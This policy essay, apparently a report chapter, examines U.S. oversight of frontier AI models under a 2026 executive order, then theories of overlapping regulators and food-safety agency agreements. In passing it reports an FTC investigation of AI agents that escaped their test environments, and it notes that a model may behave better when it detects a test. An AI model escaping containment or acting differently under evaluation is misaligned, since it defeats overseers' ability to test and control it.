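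Much of the evidence also has to stay secret. A realistic test of a model's hacking ability may use unrepaired software flaws, so publishing it would show attackers where to look. Publishing the test would also let developers train their models on the answers. Only people with security clearances can run such a test and read the results.

Speed is another advantage. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a system for examining models, and they reportedly finished it in early August, close to the deadline. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the order, and if it passed, its new Under Secretary would still have to hire staff and write rules.

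Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mostly welcomed the order. Rosen and O'Brien collected their reactions in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, which describes classified tests and closer coordination with industry as measures the government could later build on to address other dangers.

### Executive Order 14409

The first part of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computer systems. The Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), must make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, in some cases including frontier models. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily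 coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes.

The second part creates a category of "covered frontier models". Whether a model is covered depends on its hacking ability, not on the computing power used to train it. The table's "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework for developers | Treasury; Department of War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | National Cyber Director, on behalf of the White House chief of staff; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
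| Decide whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA; others in the Department of War |
| Run the clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director; NSA; CISA |

A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability, and the NSA director decides.
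3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute, points out that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time developers give them. He also wants the framework to specify how a company should act on the findings before releasing a model, which the order does not do.

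Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The legal site Just Security argued that the administration would have needed a statute to create one lawfully, and the order cites none. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets the clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but notes that a government test for dangerous models is the first thing a mandatory system would need.

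The order puts the president at the top, with his cyber and science advisers beside him. Below him, the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments share the design work as equals, and the NSA director alone decides which models qualify. Commerce has an advisory role, although NIST, which is part of Commerce, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine major models before and after release. The order does not name the FDA, the FTC or the bank regulators, though they may be among the "other agencies" with which the three departments may coordinate "as appropriate". It also does not say who settles disagreements among the three, so these would presumably go to the White House.

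### Two models offline for 18 days

The government's first major action against a model did not follow this chart. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. However, the new tests and framework were not due until August, so the agencies had no agreed procedure.

According to Rasser, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended a 24-hour scramble that began with the Amazon researchers' finding. The licence requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim.

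Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is unsettled whether those rules cover a customer's questions to a hosted model, but Executive Order 14409 did not prevent Commerce from acting. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws. A president can therefore promise not to license models under one order while a department restricts them under a different law.

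Supporters of a security-led approach can point out that the government dealt with a suspected danger within a day, which few regulators could do. But acting that fast also cut off Anthropic's American customers, although the restriction was aimed at foreigners. Rasser mainly objects that, without a standard way to check claims of danger, the government may take one technology company's word against another's. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers proportionate to the problem. This would keep the security expertise but lose some of the speed, since Congress would have to act first.

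### The unpublished framework

On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce letter, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked it to drop a planned open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The administration's request had thus delayed the broad release of a leading model by about two weeks.

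In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the president now determines what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. The think tank leans towards the Democrats, but Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, came to a similar conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice.

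The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its publication, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small company may therefore have to guess at rules that its largest competitors have read. In October, Conner noted that it was also unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could hinder testing by bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

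Calling the arrangement "licensing" may claim more than outsiders can show. The evidence is mainly two releases, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree to a short delay. But the arrangement could be worse for a developer than licensing in one respect, because a company can usually challenge the refusal of a licence in court, while a request is hard to appeal against, especially if the company has agreed to it.

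Before the order, the conservative James Madison Institute warned that a White House that vets models could extract concessions from developers, because their revenue would depend on its approval. Conner describes a hypothetical abuse in which an administration makes its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's, but he does not allege that this has happened. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the law required disclosure and allowed courts to review the decision.

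The administration generally replies that it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Vice President JD Vance made this argument in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The executive order calls for a classified testing process and for protection of developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Security and trade secrets are good reasons to withhold test questions and results, but they do not explain why the public cannot know how long a review takes or how a developer can object to a decision.

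### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Its four leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office.

They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Bessent had separately helped develop the plan for a FINRA-style body.

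Trump tasked the Force with coordinating the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and managing the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It cannot order a developer to repair a model, although some of its members run agencies with their own powers.

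One of those agencies, Ferguson's FTC, is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, while the Force is supposed to coordinate with the same companies. Ferguson's membership could help the Force learn from the investigation, but it could also lead the companies to expect gentler treatment from the FTC if they cooperate with the White House. Michael's position is awkward too, since he publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

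The Force also complicates the June chart. None of its four leaders comes from the Treasury, Homeland Security or Commerce, and the June order gave neither Clayton nor Ferguson a named role in reviewing models. If the NSA director and the Force disagreed about a release, an outsider would find it hard to say whose view should prevail.

### The testing centre's two masters

On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term temporarily keeps the old one's legal definition, so renaming the centre gave it no new powers.

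CAISSI is still legally part of Commerce, and its acting director also heads NIST, its parent institute. In practice, its staff have begun to answer to the White House as well. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who described the new reporting line as informal.

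Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to a centre that has struggled with a small budget and frequent changes of director. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

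CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the timing does little to show whether the White House was responsible. Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, before the October plan, but Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April. An informal reporting line makes responsibility harder to trace because it may leave no record of who gave an instruction.

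### What the arrangement leaves out

Executive orders are easy to revoke. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. Yet some of the tasks in Trump's own order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two presidents with very different views on regulation thus wanted the government to examine frontier models. That work may well continue under the next president, but developers cannot count on the same rules or the same agency.

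An order also cannot supply new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also notes that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The security agencies are customers of the developers whose models they examine. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to delay it, or may favour developers that accept its terms. The NSA has a further conflict, because it could use a weakness it finds with a model's help to spy on other countries, and reporting the weakness for repair would end that use.

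The focus on hacking leaves out other dangers. Bearman wants the tests to also cover whether models can help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether they can speed up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien points out that developers use their most capable models internally long before release and may never release some of them. It is unclear whether the order covers such models, and a developer with no plans to release one has less reason to ask whether it does.

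The absence of sectoral regulators matters even for defense against hacking. Jam Kraprayoon, also at the institute, warns that a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team will not become much safer just by being given a powerful model. Someone has to adapt the model to the hospital's equipment and test it there. The health department and the FDA know more about that equipment than the NSA does, but the order gives them no specific role in this work.

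### The Monday update under the executive order

If the hypothetical Monday update had made the model much better at breaking into hospital networks, the security agencies would have been well placed to measure the new ability in secret, and trusted partners could have repaired their systems before criminals got access.

The fault in the example made the model worse at following instructions in long texts. A test of hacking ability would probably miss it, and the order would not require the developer to report the wrong doses. The Treasury's clearinghouse might accept a report of the bank's leak if it treated the fault as a software vulnerability. It could then coordinate a repair with the developer, which would also help the hospital. But the clearinghouse is voluntary, and a pharmacist who sees a wrong dose is unlikely to think of reporting it to a cybersecurity office at the Treasury.

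The White House could also telephone the developer. After June, a developer would probably take the call seriously, and it might repair the model before an agency could draft an order. But someone would first have to convince the White House that the problem was urgent. The warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury Secretary through Amazon's chief executive, and a hospital pharmacist has no comparable way to reach the Secretary.

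## Is overlap between agencies waste or insurance?

If someone cannot reach one agency, another might still be able to act if the law gives it the power. Plans for overseeing frontier models differ on whether the law should provide this backup. The FRONTIER Act would let only the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, and the EU has given the AI Office exclusive power over many AI systems. Mills's suggestions for Britain would instead let several regulators apply consumer law to the same chatbot.

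When two agencies' work overlaps, taxpayers fund two sets of staff and companies answer two sets of questions. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that contractors on Chinese public-private partnerships faced higher compliance costs where more of the agencies' work was redundant. A second agency justifies this extra expense and work only if it prevents enough harm that the first would have missed.

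### The argument from engineering

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the belief that duplication in government is simply waste. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, and he argued that governments can do the same with agencies. He saw the American separation of powers and federal system as examples of useful redundancy. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen illustrates the idea in *Designing Agencies* (2011) with jets, which can usually land safely after one engine fails, and with cars that have both seat belts and airbags.

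Suppose an agency that examines AI models misses a dangerous fault 20 percent of the time. The table shows how often such a fault would go undetected if a second, equally capable agency also examined the models. The rates are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Dangerous faults that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | | 20 percent |
| Two independent agencies, either of which can act | 0.20 × 0.20 | 4 percent |
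| Two independent agencies that must both agree before acting | 1 − (0.80 × 0.80) | 36 percent |
| Two independent agencies that relax until each misses half of all faults | 0.50 × 0.50 | 25 percent |
| Two agencies that partly rely on the same faulty test | 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9 × 1/9) | About 11 percent |

Landau's argument corresponds to the second row, where only one fault in 25 escapes. It holds only if each agency can stop a fault on its own. If the law instead requires both to agree before stopping a fault, one agency's mistake lets the fault through, so two agencies do worse than one.

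Letting either agency act alone produces more false alarms, however. If each agency independently condemns 5 percent of harmless models by mistake, together they will stop almost 10 percent. Requiring both to agree would stop only 0.25 percent. The better arrangement therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Many people would accept some false alarms about models that might help someone make a biological weapon, but fewer would accept them about a homework helper.

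### When each agency relies on the other

Landau's calculation assumes that an agency works equally hard whether or not another agency is checking the same model. Gersen points out that politicians often see only the agencies' combined result. If a dangerous model gets through, Congress may not be able to tell which agency was careless, so each agency has less reason to be careful.

If two agencies miss faults independently and at the same rate, the share of faults both miss is that rate squared. The pair would miss 20 percent, the same as one careful agency, if each missed about 45 percent, which is the square root of 0.20. Above that rate, Congress would have done better with one careful agency. But each agency's miss rate would have to more than double from 20 percent to get there. If each relaxed only enough to miss 30 percent, the pair would miss just 9 percent.

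*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to work out when agencies' reliance on each other becomes a serious problem. In the model, a political principal, such as Congress, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy goals, which may conflict with the principal's, and they choose their policies or how hard to work. Earlier theories had treated the agencies' behaviour as fixed.

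Ting found that giving several agencies the same task can help a principal whose goals differ from theirs. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the principal's goals. In that case, several agencies may achieve less than one, because each leaves work to the others. A principal that can take the task away from an agency may not need a second one.

This means that if Congress wanted strict testing of frontier models, a second agency would help most if Congress distrusted the first, perhaps because it worried that the Commerce Department cares more about the success of American AI companies than about strict testing. But if staff at the department's testing centre were already determined to find faults, a second testing body could make them feel less responsible for doing so. Threatening to abolish the centre would be a poor substitute for a second agency if no other civilian body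 could do the work.

Sharing information can make agencies rely on each other even more. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* analyses several groups of legislators who can each pay to investigate the same agency. Each group can learn from the others' investigations, so at some levels of cost they investigate less than would serve their joint interests. Regulators that automatically received each other's test results would be similarly tempted to wait for another agency to do the testing. They should still share the results, but somebody also has to decide who runs which test.

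### Separate agencies, shared mistakes

Two hard-working agencies can still make the same mistake. The last row of the table assumes that half of each agency's misses come from one faulty test that both use. Out of 100 dangerous faults, both agencies miss 10 because of that test. Each agency misses another 10 of the remaining 90 for other reasons, and on average about one of those faults is missed by both. In total, about 11 faults go undetected, nearly three times as many as if the agencies' errors were independent.

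Adding a third agency that used the same test would only reduce the number of missed faults to about 10, and adding more could not bring it below that. Fixing half of the test's blind spots would reduce it to about six with just two agencies. Sharing a test also leaves less room for carelessness, because the pair becomes worse than one careful agency once each misses more than 40 percent of faults, compared with 45 percent if they used separate tests.

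Agencies that oversee frontier models are likely to share mistakes in this way, because developers run many of the tests themselves. Even the EU's AI Office usually has to start with a developer's documents. If the developer in the hypothetical Monday update never tested its model on long patient records, a model regulator, a medical regulator and a bank supervisor could all read its report and miss the fault. The three agencies would appear to have checked the model separately, even though they all relied on the same tests.

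Separate tests help, but their results may not be independent, because agencies recruit from the same small group of specialists, who may favour the same methods. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, all the agencies' results could be misleading.

Agencies are less likely to share blind spots if they use different kinds of evidence. A testing centre can examine how a model behaves before release, while a medical regulator can collect reports of injuries afterwards. If a test misses a fault, a pharmacist can still notice a wrong dose and report it to the regulator. This pair may therefore catch more problems than two testing centres would, with less duplicated work.

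*The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) similarly distinguishes overlapping rules that substitute for each other from those that complement each other, and applies the distinction to disputes between agencies. A spare engine is a substitute because it does the same job as the engine that failed. Injury reports complement a laboratory test because they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

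### Competition or neglect

Gersen classifies grants of power by whether they go to one agency or several, and by whether they cover the whole problem or only part of it. He calls a gap in authority "underlap". A vague statute can make it unclear whether one agency, two or none has the power to act.

In a 2006 article on overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction, Gersen argued that lawmakers may benefit from uncertainty about which agency is in charge. If two agencies both want authority over a new field, each has a reason to develop expertise in it. Congress can then give the field to the agency that made the greater effort. The argument assumes that agencies want the new authority and that Congress will watch them closely enough to reward the better one.

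Competition could also lead agencies to rush out poor rules to claim a field first, or to interpret the same law differently. Gersen acknowledges both risks but does not think different interpretations are always harmful. A word in a statute may reasonably mean one thing for banks and another for hospitals.

American courts have often tried to avoid conflicts between agencies by treating one agency as the authoritative interpreter of a law. In a 1991 workplace safety case, the Supreme Court deferred to the Secretary of Labor instead of the commission that hears disputes. Gersen objected that this approach weakens competition between agencies, which Congress may have wanted. The objection has mattered less since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations merely because a statute is ambiguous.

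In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), William Buzbee argued that when many regulators could each address part of a problem, such as urban sprawl, they may neglect it rather than compete over it. He assumed that regulators have limited resources and care about political credit and blame. A regulator that takes on such a problem has to pay for the research and face the opposition, while others may share the credit for any success. If nobody acts, the public does not know whom to blame. Each regulator may therefore leave the problem alone, even though they would all prefer that someone solved it.

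Buzbee called this a regulatory commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin by overgrazing because nobody has enough reason to protect it. In a regulatory commons, regulators use their powers too little.

Which account fits better probably depends on what an agency can gain. In 2026, several powerful departments took an interest in the hacking abilities of new models. Investigating the wrong doses in the Monday example would bring less political reward, and an agency that pursued the developer would have to defend its legal authority and explain a technical fault. The FDA would find it easier to deal with the dosing tool and leave the model to someone else. To prevent that, Congress could name one agency that must investigate the model or explain publicly why it won't.

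### Two regulators watching one company

A company may also behave differently when it answers to two regulators. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, analyse a company that carries out a socially useful project. The project's cost is:

c = θ − e₁ + e₂

Here θ is the underlying cost, which only the company knows. The manager can reduce the total cost through effort, e₁, or increase it through self-dealing, e₂, for instance by buying overpriced supplies from a business the manager owns. The regulators cannot observe effort directly, but they can monitor the company for evidence of self-dealing and set a target for the project's total cost. Two regulators are more likely to find evidence than one.

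The case for a second regulator depends on that advantage. Without it, a single regulator could achieve any result that two could, and would avoid conflicts between them. The case also depends on the company keeping its underlying cost secret. If the regulators knew that cost, they could get the ideal behaviour through well-designed incentives, and having one regulator or two would make no difference.

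Caro Burnett and Carrasco compare three degrees of coordination:

| What the regulators decide together | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, cost targets and payments to the company | The best outcome possible given what the company can hide |
| Monitoring and cost targets, but not payments | More monitoring and looser cost targets than under full coordination; in the main example, more self-dealing than with one regulator |
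| Neither monitoring nor payments | Even more monitoring, with equally loose cost targets; in the main example, less self-dealing than with one regulator |

In both cases, the company puts less effort into cutting costs than under full coordination. The regulators monitor more because catching self-dealing also makes it cheaper for the company to work efficiently, and each regulator counts this as a benefit of its own monitoring. They then rely on monitoring and relax the cost target. Partial coordination can therefore lead to more self-dealing than having the regulators choose their monitoring separately.

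Khalil and colleagues found earlier that uncoordinated overseers monitor less. Caro Burnett and Carrasco attribute their different result to their assumptions that the two regulators' monitoring is complementary and that regulators can also set cost targets. Economic theory therefore gives no general answer on whether two regulators will monitor a company too much or too little.

AI regulators do not usually pay developers or set cost targets, so the comparison is loose. The closest parallel is the choice between inspecting how a developer works and requiring a result, such as a maximum rate of dosing errors. If the parallel holds, two uncoordinated agencies might inspect developers often but accept weak results.

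### Why agencies fight over some tasks and refuse others

These theories do little to explain why an agency might fight for one task and refuse another. An older explanation, associated with the economist William Niskanen, is that officials try to increase their budgets. Gersen reports that the evidence for this is mixed and that agencies do not seem to systematically seek more jurisdiction. They may care more about autonomy, the freedom to do their main work without interference.

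An agency that values autonomy may turn down new power if using it would provoke controversy or conflict with other agencies. The FDA said for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, then changed its position. The EPA told the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and lost. Britain's FCA may have similar reasons for insisting that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, although it may also be right about the law.

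Agencies' desire for autonomy can therefore cause both turf conflicts and gaps in oversight. A bank supervisor might resist if an AI regulator tries to set rules for banks' AI assistants, because overseeing them is part of the supervisor's main work. The same supervisor might refuse to investigate the underlying model, because that would take staff away from supervising banks and draw the agency into disputes about other industries.

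A legal duty to cooperate does not remove this concern. In *Not Whether to Coordinate, But How*, Milman, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied local agencies under California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act. The agencies share groundwater basins, so one agency's decisions can lower its neighbours' water levels. The Act requires them to coordinate but leaves them considerable choice about how.

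The researchers examined how four worries affected that choice. An agency might fear an unfair division of costs, a partner that breaks its promises, punishment by the state if their joint effort fails, or a loss of autonomy. These worries can call for different arrangements. For example, a binding agreement can guard against broken promises but limit an agency's independence. The researchers found that the worry about autonomy took priority over the others.

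Water agencies in one state differ greatly from national AI regulators, but the finding suggests that a law telling agencies to "coordinate" may lead them to cooperate only in ways that barely limit their independence. The EU AI Act's duty to coordinate national authorities is vague enough to allow this.

### When agencies cooperate by choice

U.S. federal agencies often write rules together even when no law requires it. The *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, contains almost 3,000 joint rules from 1997 to 2016. In each of the presidential terms that began in 1997 and 2001, about 36 percent of the possible pairs among 32 major departments and agencies issued at least one joint rule. The share averaged about 12 percent over the next three terms.

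Shared legal authority seems to be a precondition for agencies to make rules together. From 1997 to 2012, no two agencies issued a joint rule unless at least one major law gave power to both, and pairs with more laws in common were more likely to cooperate. This does not prove that overlap causes cooperation, since Congress may give shared powers to agencies whose work is already connected, and some of the laws may have required joint rules.

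Agencies also cooperate more when their political views are close to each other but far from the president's, according to a statistical comparison of the same pairs of agencies over time that accounted for shared laws and differences in staffing. For agencies unusually far from the president, a typical increase in their agreement with each other raised the chance of a joint rule from about 25 percent to 33 percent. Agencies close to the president showed no such increase.

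The White House office that reviews regulations requested changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to rules from a single agency. A likely explanation is that the White House finds a joint position harder to dismiss. In early 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency jointly recommended reopening the economy more slowly than President Trump publicly wanted. He did not accept all of their advice, but his plan moved towards it.

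Two agencies that found the same dangerous fault in a frontier model might likewise be harder to overrule than one. But joint rules take time, because officials from both agencies have to agree on a draft, send it to their superiors and meet again to deal with the changes. That delay may be acceptable for a standard for testing medical AI, but it would be far too long for a model that is already giving wrong doses. The FDA and the bank regulators also have few laws in common, so they are unlikely to work together unless Congress gives them a shared task.

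### Where overlap is worth its cost

Congress would not necessarily remove overlap by putting all AI oversight in one department. In *Functional Government in 3-D*, Camacho and Glicksman (2014) distinguish how centralised power is from how much it overlaps and how closely agencies coordinate. They criticise President Obama's 2012 plan to merge six business and trade agencies for confusing these questions. The plan was supposed to reduce duplication, but two divisions of the new department could both have handled statistics about small businesses. Congress could have reduced duplication without a merger by giving the existing agencies clearer, separate tasks.

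*Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (2021) argues that the best structure for one government function, such as inspection, may be wrong for another, such as setting standards. A legislature can therefore have several agencies look for faults in frontier models without letting all of them write rules for developers.

Overlap is most useful for finding faults when missing one could do far more harm than a false alarm and the agencies use different evidence. It is also useful when lawmakers distrust the first agency or fear that the industry will capture it. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) suggests that more overlap might have stopped firms from choosing the weakest regulator. But if lawmakers can't see what each agency did, both may become less careful.

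A single agency makes more sense when a second would only repeat the first one's tests, or when specialists are so scarce that dividing them would leave two weak teams. It is also better for setting technical requirements, because a developer cannot build one model that satisfies two contradictory rules. When investigating a problem is expensive and earns little political credit, one agency needs a clear duty to deal with it.

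Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination can preserve the benefits of overlap while reducing its costs. For the Monday update, the FDA and the bank regulators could each look for harm in their own fields and send their findings to one agency responsible for the model. That agency would have a deadline to order a repair or explain why none was needed. If it missed the deadline, a second agency with backup authority could order the repair without the first agency's consent.

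## Do agreements between agencies hold? Evidence from food regulation

If several agencies look for harm from AI models and one of them is responsible for ordering repairs, they need to share their findings and settle who acts. Congress can write these duties into a statute, but agencies often set them out themselves in a memorandum of understanding, which courts seldom enforce. American food regulators have relied on dozens of such agreements for decades. One that has worked fairly well covers a product that passes from one agency to another at a fixed point, but in other cases the agencies lost track of what they had signed.

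### From consultation to presidential direction

Congress and the president have several ways to make agencies work together. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | What an agency has to do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Ask another agency's view before acting | A court may overturn its decision, if a statute required the consultation |
| Memorandum of understanding | Keep promises it made to another agency | Usually nothing, apart from a complaint to its superiors |
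| Concurrence | Get another agency's consent | Its decision cannot take effect |
| Joint rulemaking | Agree with another agency on one rule or matching rules | There is no joint rule; once they issue one, it binds companies |
| Direction from above | Follow the president's instructions | The president can replace its leaders or bring in another agency |

The order is only rough because some duties to consult are much stronger than others. Freeman and Rossi point out that the EPA "may consult" other agencies about a new pesticide, which it could probably do without permission. But before it writes general pesticide rules, it must ask the Departments of Agriculture and Health for their views. If they reply within 30 days, it must publish their comments and its response. The agency that licenses dams must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with its legal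 duties.

A duty to consult can be much harder to ignore than a memorandum, and can even amount to a veto. Federal agencies must consult the government's wildlife experts before major actions that could threaten a protected species. The agencies don't have to follow the advice, but ignoring it exposes them to penalties and makes it easier for a court to overturn the decision.

Concurrence gives the second agency an open veto. For example, the Interior Department needs the EPA's consent to issue rules on coal mining waste.

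Joint rules are less common. The National Archives counted 139 in 2010, or 3.9 percent of all federal rules that year. Agencies have used them to align requirements that would otherwise conflict, such as fuel economy and emissions standards for cars.

Presidents can direct agencies to consult, sign a memorandum or write a joint rule even if Congress has not required it. Scholars disagree about whether a president can also dictate the result when a statute gives the decision to an agency.

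### What a memorandum contains

Agencies still use memoranda to settle old disputes. In March 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission signed one to address what the SEC's chairman called "regulatory turf wars", according to A&O Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Enter Memorandum Of Understanding To Promote Cross Agency Collaboration* (2026).

Most memoranda are short, often under ten pages. Five kinds of clause do much of the work:

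- Division of tasks: under a 1954 agreement, either the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission brings a case over a prescription drug advertisement, but not both unless the public interest requires it.
- Information sharing: a 2005 agreement sets out how the federal energy regulator can get confidential futures trading data and to whom it may show them.
- Deadlines: a 2009 agreement on power lines gives agencies timelines for reviewing an application.
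- Dispute resolution: a 2009 agreement on energy efficiency labels set up a board of senior officials from both agencies. Such a board can deadlock, so a stronger clause would name one person to decide.
- Review: some agreements set a date by which the agencies must reconsider them.

The power line agreement was a second attempt. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for lines across federal land. The department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. The 2009 version replaced this sequence with a combined review and a single set of records. It also gave the lead to the departments that manage most of the land, instead of the Department of Energy, which had to chase them. White House officials took part in the negotiations. Freeman and Rossi present the 2009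 version as better designed, but they wrote too soon afterwards to show that it got lines built faster.

Courts seldom enforce memoranda because agencies usually adopt them without the public notice and comment that would make a rule binding. Many also include a sentence denying outsiders any rights under the agreement. A patient harmed because one agency failed to warn another would therefore struggle to show that the first agency had broken a legal duty. The agencies are unlikely to sue each other, since both usually answer to the president. In a rare exception, a federal court in Colorado was willing in 2006 to review commitments about water in a memorandum.

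An agency can also use an agreement against another agency in a dispute over authority. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, one bank regulator relied on an agreement to limit another's access to the bank.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, commissioned a report on these problems from Freeman and Rossi, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012). They described memoranda as promising because agencies can negotiate them without Congress, but unstable because an unhappy agency can stop cooperating. They recommended stronger coordination from the White House. Freeman had worked there on energy and climate policy in 2009 and 2010, so she knew several of these negotiations well, though she may also have been inclined to think White House involvement helps.

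The Administrative Conference of the United States responded in June 2012 by recommending that agencies put measures of progress and expiry dates in their agreements, and publish any agreements that affect the public. When it returned to the subject in June 2026, agencies with related responsibilities had hundreds of agreements with each other but still no common framework for managing them, according to its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026).

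The new recommendation again calls for measures of progress and an expiry or review date. It also calls for agencies to include a procedure for disputes, put one official in charge of each agreement, and keep a list of all the agreements they have signed. Agreements among three or more agencies should have a lead agency, joint leaders or a coordinating group.

This is sensible advice, but the Conference cannot make anyone follow it. It had to repeat some of the same points after 14 years, which suggests that many agencies had not adopted them. The recommendation also lets agencies withhold agreements whose disclosure would harm national security. This exception could cover much of what the security agencies agree about frontier models.

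### Seventy-one agreements on food

The FDA oversees almost 80 percent of the American food supply, while the Department of Agriculture oversees meat, poultry and some egg products. The division produces odd results for foods that combine ingredients. Department of Agriculture inspectors visit a cannery at least daily if it cans beans with meat, while the FDA inspects a cannery that makes beans without meat once every one to five years. Both agencies inspect a cannery that makes both products.

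The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 1,451 plants that both agencies inspected. In GAO's *Oversight of Food Safety Activities* (2005), the manager of a plant making crab cakes and breaded chicken said he had to keep separate safety plans for seafood and poultry. The agencies based their requirements on the same model but expected different things in the plans.

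In *Overseeing the U.S. Food Supply* (2005), GAO found 71 agreements among the FDA, the USDA, the EPA and the National Marine Fisheries Service, which inspects seafood plants for a fee. About a third stressed the need to reduce duplication. But officials had trouble identifying the agreements their own agencies had signed, and the agencies often disagreed about how many there were.

The auditors examined two inspection agreements closely and found that the agencies were not fully following either:

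- The FDA and the Department of Agriculture had agreed to exchange information about plants they both inspected. The FDA did not routinely use the department's findings when it chose which plants to visit.
- The FDA had agreed to take account of the fisheries service's seafood inspections. It was not using the results, which could have let it inspect those plants less often.

GAO chose these two agreements because the agencies spend most of their money on inspection. Two agreements chosen this way cannot show how well the other 69 worked. But if the agencies were not using agreements about their main work, they may have given less important ones even less attention.

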